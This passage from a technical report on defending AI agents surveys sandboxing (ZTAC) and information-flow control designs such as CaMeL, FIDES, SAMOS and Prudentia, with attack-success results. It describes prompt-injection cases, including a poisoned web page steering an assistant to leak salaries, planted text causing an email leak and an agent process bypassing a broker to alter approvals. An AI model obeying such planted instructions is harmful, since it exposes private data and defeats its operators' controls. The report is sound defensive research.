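| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox stopped only ten more attacks than the allowlist alone. It limited where commands could write and blocked their network access, but let them read any file on the computer. The assistant's own process ran outside the sandbox. On the manager's laptop, a compromised assistant could still read the payroll under such a sandbox.

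The fourth row shows why the limits must cover every route. Without the cell, the broker performed exactly as well against attacks that went through it, but all ten attacks in which the assistant's process bypassed the broker succeeded. In some of these, the process altered the broker's records, including its list of approvals.

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced flaws that researchers had found in real products in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and the allowlist and command sandbox together stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review. Commey recreated the flaws in a test environment and did not run the products themselves, so these results don't show how current versions of the products would perform.

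The 14 held attacks are stopped only if the reviewer rejects them, and reviewers often click "Allow". Commey also tested a version of ZTAC with no approval step, in which all the sensitive requests ran. In that version 20 attacks succeeded, compared with two when approval was required, but that is still far fewer than 56. Twenty is a fair estimate of the result with a reviewer who approves everything.

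Some of the defences back each other up. Removing only the rule against following links, or only the ban on programs starting other programs, let no further attacks through. An attack that changed a folder after it was checked but before it was used never succeeded with at least one of these defences in place, but it succeeded in all ten trials with both removed.

### What the confinement costs

ZTAC prompted for approval eight times during the 46 operations. The three operations that failed were starting one program from another, setting up a separate Python environment, and reading a protected configuration file from a script. The three workflows that failed involved a separate Python environment, a build that starts several programs, and saving changes without the step where a person can review them. A programmer would run into these limits often, because building software normally means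 starting many programs.

A help assistant only reads files and sends text to a model, so these failures wouldn't affect it. If its folder contains only harmless files, it should seldom need approval.

An empty request to the broker took a median of 4.0 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent saving a record that stops anyone from reusing an old request. Reading a small file also took 4.0 milliseconds, so the broker adds less than a second a day for an assistant that reads 200 files daily. Programs started through the broker took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual in the cases measured. Delays might be a bigger problem on a server with many assistants, because the broker handles one request at a time and can manage only about 300 small reads a second.

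### How far to trust the result

The result of 2 out of 74 doesn't imply a 3% chance of failure, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what an attacker might try. Commey designed both ZTAC and the tests, and an independent team would probably think of other attacks. Commey also used one small Python project for every test and sent requests from scripts instead of a finished AI product.

Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while writing the tests and reviewing the code. One was an ordinary bug that broke a harmless command. The other seven were mismatches between a name and an object, the problem ZTAC was supposed to solve. In one, the broker tied an approval to the wording of the request, so the approval stayed valid even after the approved name pointed to a different file. Commey tied it to the file instead. In another, the broker treated names as case-sensitive if the file didn't exist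 yet, and now it always ignores case. Commey repaired all eight before the final test, but says that extending the tests kept turning up new mismatches, so there may well be more.

ZTAC also exists only as a macOS prototype, so the manager can't install it on Windows. It relies on a sandbox interface that Apple discourages developers from using. A Linux version would need a different way to protect single files, because Landlock, the kernel feature that Sandlock uses for its fixed file rules, can't block one file in a folder that a program is allowed to access.

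### What can still get through

The kernel enforces the cell's limits, so an attacker who finds a kernel flaw may be able to escape the cell. Commey did not test Apple's sandbox for such flaws. Running the cell inside a virtual machine would add a second barrier.

A flaw in the broker could expose everything the broker can open. The broker and its supporting code come to 3,164 lines, 50% more than Janus, not counting the software libraries they use. A firm could limit the damage by running the broker under a separate account that can read only the help folder, so even a faulty broker couldn't open the payroll.

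ZTAC can't determine whether a file is safe for a person to use later, or whether a new step in a help file is correct. It holds changes to files on its list of those that other programs will run, but someone has to keep adding to that list as programs change.

Both attacks that succeeded against the full system sent a disguised secret to a permitted address. Checks on files can't prevent this once the assistant has legitimately read the secret. Commey suggests either tracking data from the file to the outgoing request, or never giving one assistant both confidential data and a way to send it out. The second option suits the help assistant, but an assistant that answers questions about employees' pay needs tracking.

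## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

If the firm wants the help assistant to answer questions about pay as well as printers, the assistant has good reason to read both the printer manufacturer's web page and the payroll spreadsheet. File permissions can allow both, but they can't express the rule that text on the web page must not decide what happens to the salaries. A permission controls whether a program may open a file, and has no effect on what the program does with the contents after reading them.

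*Information-flow control* tracks data after it is read and restricts where it may go next. Each piece of data gets a *label* that records how secret the data is and how far the system trusts its source. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on AI agents and judged that most violated the principle of secure information flow, often along with another principle such as least privilege.

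### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out how a military computer could hold documents at several levels of secrecy without letting secrets pass to a lower level. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* calls their two rules the simple-security property and the *-property ("star property"). The first lets a program read only at or below its own level, and the second lets it write only at or above that level. A program working at the secret level can therefore read an unclassified map but can't copy a secret report into an unclassified file, even if an attacker wrote the program. Sandhu notes that the model doesn't cover covert channels.

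Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In his strict version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data more trustworthy than itself. An assistant following the strict version could never open an outside web page. Biba's milder "low-water mark" version suits a help assistant much better. It lets a program read anything, but the program's own trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

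*Computer Security* (Ray, 2018) explains that a system needs separate labels for secrecy and trust. On a single scale from low to high, Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules would let data move only up and Biba's trust rules would let it move only down, so no data could move between levels. The payroll is secret and trustworthy, and a stranger's web page is neither, but other combinations are just as common. The firm's help files, for example, are trustworthy but not secret.

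The trust rules also depend more on the program's good behavior than the secrecy rules do. According to Purdue University's *Access Control*, a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce bad data without having read any bad data. The secrecy rules therefore hold even if an attacker chooses every action the assistant takes. The trust rules hold only if the model behaves properly until it reads something untrustworthy. They protect well against a poisoned help file, but poorly against a model or plugin that was malicious from the start.

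### From labels to decisions

The algorithm needs to keep only two values for the assistant's context, which is everything the model currently has in its prompt. Let *s* be the context's secrecy, with 0 for public and 1 for confidential, and let *t* be its trust, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. When the assistant reads an item with secrecy *s*ᵢ and trust *t*ᵢ, the system sets

*s* = max(*s*, *s*ᵢ) and *t* = min(*t*, *t*ᵢ).

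Each destination has a clearance *c*, the highest secrecy it may receive, and a required trust *r*. The system allows an output only if

*s* ≤ *c* and *t* ≥ *r*.

In this example, a poisoned page on the printer manufacturer's website contains an instruction to send out the salaries and change an account number. The context starts as public and trusted because it holds only the manager's question.

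| Step | Label of the source or destination | Context after the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the printer page | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted | Allow |
| 2. Read the payroll | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted | Allow |
| 3. Send a message to the manufacturer | Cleared for public data, requires no trust | Unchanged | Refuse, because the context is confidential |
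| 4. Change an account number in the payroll | Cleared for confidential data, requires trust | Unchanged | Refuse, because the context is untrusted |

The system doesn't have to recognise the injection, because it would make the same decisions if the page were harmless. The drawback of this is that it would refuse an honest question about a paper jam in step 3, even if the message contained no salaries.

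The result is better if the assistant reads the two sources in separate contexts, each of which starts from the manager's own request.

| Attempt | Context that has read only the printer page | Context that has read only the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Public, untrusted | Confidential, trusted |
| Send a message to the manufacturer | Allow | Refuse |
| Change an account number in the payroll | Refuse | Allow |

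Now the assistant can do both jobs. The poisoned page may still influence the message to the manufacturer, but that context contains no salaries to send. The separation holds only if the labels stay attached to the data. If the context with the printer page can write instructions for the payroll context, those instructions must carry the untrusted label, and the payroll context then loses its right to edit.

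### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds this separation into the agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposed it, based on an earlier idea of Willison's, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes its parts. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program to carry out the request. It never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the outside text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. A conventional program called an interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and passes values from one step to the next.

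If the manager asks CaMeL to send the trainee the manufacturer's instructions for printing labels, CaMeL plans to fetch the page, have the quarantined model extract the instructions, and send them to the trainee. Hostile text on the page can make the instructions wrong, but it can't add a step that opens the payroll, because CaMeL finished the plan before reading the page.

The fixed plan doesn't protect the data that moves through it, so the interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy could refuse to email a salary to anyone not tagged as one of the salary's permitted readers.

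Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while exposed to text planted to divert them. The banking part has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran everything three times. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels. These are the results with the model GPT-5.2.

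| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

CaMeL's attack figures cover only the runs that finished, and 16 tasks are too few for precise completion rates. Still, the policy checks clearly prevented a lot of useful work here, and few attacks were left for them to stop. Few were left because, as Garby and colleagues explain, the fixed plan defeats many attacks without any labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs an action that a sensible plan for the task would never include.

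The one successful attack on CaMeL in the table was an exception among those 97 pairs. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever actions the file listed, so whoever wrote the file regained control. The attack failed when the policy checks were on.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. CaMeL raises a variable's label when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable. If the secret makes the program skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Labels are also lost after a failure, because the code that requests a new plan runs outside the interpreter and starts each attempt with clean labels, even though the failure may have depended on a secret. Leaking one bit per failure would be tolerable,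 but an attacker who can cause many retries can collect many bits.

Their fix is to run the whole agent, including the retries, inside an interpreter that tracks labels everywhere. They proved its security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Randori first tests its plan in a simulated copy of the bank, so its failures happen before it reads any real data.

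Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attacker who sees the contents of a refused request may learn about private notes, but that seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless. Error messages and shared logs should therefore leave out the request's contents.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead uses a compiler to check the agent's code before it runs. Code that handles classified data passes only if it has no way to print, write files or use the network. Garby and colleagues report that this system, TACIT, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

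### When CaMeL agents work together

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of some job applicants to a coworker. Text planted in the applicant database made the system email the applicants' details to an outsider too. Each agent followed its own plan, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treats its instruction as a trusted user's request.

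The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It passes such data along, with its labels, as values that the next planning model can't read.

The researchers tested five models on 949 combinations of task and attack. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With CaMeL in each agent separately the figure was 0.2%, and every success came through the gap between agents. With multi-CaMeL no attack succeeded. (GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which may mean only that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for recent models.)

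On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. All these tests ran without policy checks, so they measure the loss from using a fixed plan but not the loss from enforcing rules about the data. Part of the loss from a fixed plan comes from the model having to write code for data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format before the agents performed reasonably.

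### FIDES: reading only when necessary

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If the manager asks the assistant to deal with today's to-do list, the assistant has to read the list to know what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model decide what to read as it works, and tracks where that data came from and where it may go.

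When a tool returns data whose label would make the context more secret or less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, and that answer goes into another variable. If the planning model has to see the contents itself, it can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label and the assistant loses some of its permissions.

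Limiting the form of an answer can reduce this loss. Suppose the manager wants the assistant to create a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The isolated model may answer only yes or no, and FIDES records that the answer carries at most one bit. A policy can accept a single untrusted bit where it would refuse untrusted text, because one bit cannot hold an instruction, although a malicious sender can still cause a false "yes".

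FIDES can also replace the two levels of secrecy with a list of permitted readers. When the assistant combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If the trainee's pay record has the readers {manager, accountant, trainee} and a clerk's has {manager, accountant, clerk}, a comparison of the two has

{manager, accountant, trainee} ∩ {manager, accountant, clerk} = {manager, accountant}.

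The trainee can ask about their own pay but can't get the comparison. This requires a label on each row of the payroll, since one label for the whole file would keep the trainee from seeing even their own pay.

Two policies use these labels. One allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The other lets the assistant send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues tested the policies on all four parts of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The middle columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

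| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks in both agents, and hiding text in variables recovered some of the tasks the policies would otherwise have prevented. With policies, FIDES had a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and 16 points higher when both used the stronger model o1. FIDES did worse only on travel tasks, where the policies rarely hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

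The zeros leave out cases in which planted text only changed the wording of a result or caused an action that the policies permit. Costa and colleagues also gave the untrusted label to every field that an attack in the benchmark used, but a firm setting up its own labels won't have a list of the attacks in advance.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) improved FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it could avoid opening variables unnecessarily. They named the new agent Prudentia and measured how many tasks each agent finished without asking a person to approve anything. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%.

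Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is fairer than the usual one, which compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that would need constant supervision in practice. The argument is convincing for firms that do supervise their agents. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers (Microsoft, 2026).

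### SAMOS: labels on tools

CaMeL and FIDES both require a redesigned agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes SAMOS, which leaves the agent as it is. SAMOS puts a gateway between the assistant and its MCP tools, and labels the tools instead of the data. Each tool gets one confidentiality label, high or low, for what it reads and another for where it writes. The gateway keeps one label for the session and checks it at every call.

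Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub connector from Willison's example. A user asks the assistant to deal with the open problem reports in a public project, one of which contains an instruction to publish private information. Reading the reports gives the session a low label, so the gateway blocks the assistant when it then tries to open a private project.

Bell and LaPadula's rules would have allowed that read and refused the later attempt to publish. SAMOS blocks the read itself because it treats public text as a possible source of hostile instructions, so its one label covers both secrecy and trust. In the trace above, SAMOS would stop the assistant at step 2. This is safe, but anyone who asked about the printer couldn't then ask about their pay in the same session. Ntousakis suggests a separate session for each level of secrecy, which resembles the separate contexts in the trace.

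In the thesis, each tool call updates the session's label. If the assistant reads the payroll and then a public page, the second update must not lower the session's secrecy, or the gateway would lose track of the salaries.

One tool may read both public and private projects, so a fixed label on the tool can be wrong for some of what it reads. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the secrecy of what it has just read, or the developer could split it into a public tool and a private one. The thesis reports only that SAMOS can block this one attack and keep the connector working. It gives no attack rates or completion rates, so it is much weaker evidence than the tests of CaMeL and FIDES. SAMOS would probably be the easiest of the three to add to an existing product, though somebody has to label every tool by hand.

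SAMOS also needs operating-system limits, because an assistant that can run commands could open the payroll without going through the gateway. The same applies to CaMeL and FIDES if any of their tools can run arbitrary programs.

### When labels spread too far

The most common objection to information-flow control is label creep, which can leave the assistant able to do almost nothing. In the FIDES tests, for example, the ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% once it had to obey the policies.

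Separate contexts and hidden variables help when the assistant can move data without reading it, but they help less when its next action depends on the data's content. That was the case in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of its office tasks. The objection is therefore much stronger for an assistant that pays invoices than for one that answers questions. Showing an answer on the manager's own screen doesn't require trusted data, and the answer may include anything the manager is allowed to read, so the help assistant can read both a web page and the payroll and still reply.

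*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. For example, an average of 30 salaries reveals little about any one of them. Somebody would still have to set a limit on how much may be revealed and keep a running total across outputs, because several averages over slightly different groups can reveal a single salary.

### Who may release data

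The labels prevent the manager from publishing the firm's average salary, because only the manager and the accountant may read every row. Lowering the secrecy of data is called *declassification*. Accepting untrusted data as trustworthy is called *endorsement*. Neither can be left out entirely. McLean (1987) discussed a principle that would forbid any change to the level of data in use, and concluded that a model without exceptions would be too restrictive.

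Randori's plans can endorse certain outside data, which means marking it as acceptable, but the planning model must do this before it reads any of that data. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 30 without. Both successful attacks on Randori used an endorsement. Without it, the attacks would have failed, but so would the legitimate version of the same task.

Prudentia leaves endorsement to the user. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but one careless click can approve all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would notice an attack, which is optimistic given how rarely the testers of Claude Code refused dangerous commands. Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secrecy, because whether to release private data depends so much on the situation that a person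 should approve each release. Siu and colleagues note that the same disclosure can be proper customer service or a breach of privacy.

FIDES partly solves this without involving a person every time. A policy can let the assistant send data to somebody who isn't a listed reader, provided nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The manager can then email a salary to a new accountant, but a poisoned web page can't trigger the same email. This exception assumes that the model behaves as intended until it reads something untrusted. A firm guarding against an attacker who controls the assistant from the start should drop the exception and let the assistant send data only to listed readers.

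### When a label is wrong

A system that enforces a wrong label gives false assurance, because it can allow actions it should block. FIDES uses an email's addresses to work out who may read it, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. That mistake only makes the system too strict. Wrongly labelling data as trusted is more dangerous, for example if the firm labels the whole help folder as trusted and one of the files came from a forum.

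CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted. A hostile tool description, or a prompt that a colleague has tricked the manager into pasting, is therefore wrongly labelled as trusted from the start. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using signatures to justify more trust in documents from a known author. Everything else should be untrusted by default, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

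Correct labels can also disappear. If the assistant saves a note about a salary to a memory file that doesn't store labels, the note looks harmless in the next session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that records sources across sessions. It also tests whether outside text influenced an action by replacing the text with something neutral and checking whether the action would still have happened.

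On the paper's own 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. A checker based on FIDES scored 0.522. But the test measured how well each tool explained which source led to which action. FIDES itself doesn't need to detect a poisoned page's influence, because it treats every action the assistant chooses after reading the page as untrusted. NeuroTaint examines logs afterwards, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a leak.

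### False content with a correct label

A label records where a statement came from, but a statement from a known source can still be false. In the FIDES design, an instruction in an email can make the isolated model return an empty summary. The assistant then sends the empty summary to the right person without violating any policy.

Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked Randori to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of information-flow control, and note that CaMeL's designers had encountered the same attack and excluded it from their threat model. Randori can block the attack only by refusing to make any payment based on an untrusted file, which would also block the payment the user wanted.

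That refusal is probably right for payments, and a person can check the account number against an earlier record. It would be excessive for the help assistant, since most answers about printers depend on what the manufacturer has written. The harness can instead print the source beside each answer, taking it from the data's label rather than from the model. Staff would then see that the steps for printing address labels came from an outside website, and could be more careful if those steps included changing a security setting.
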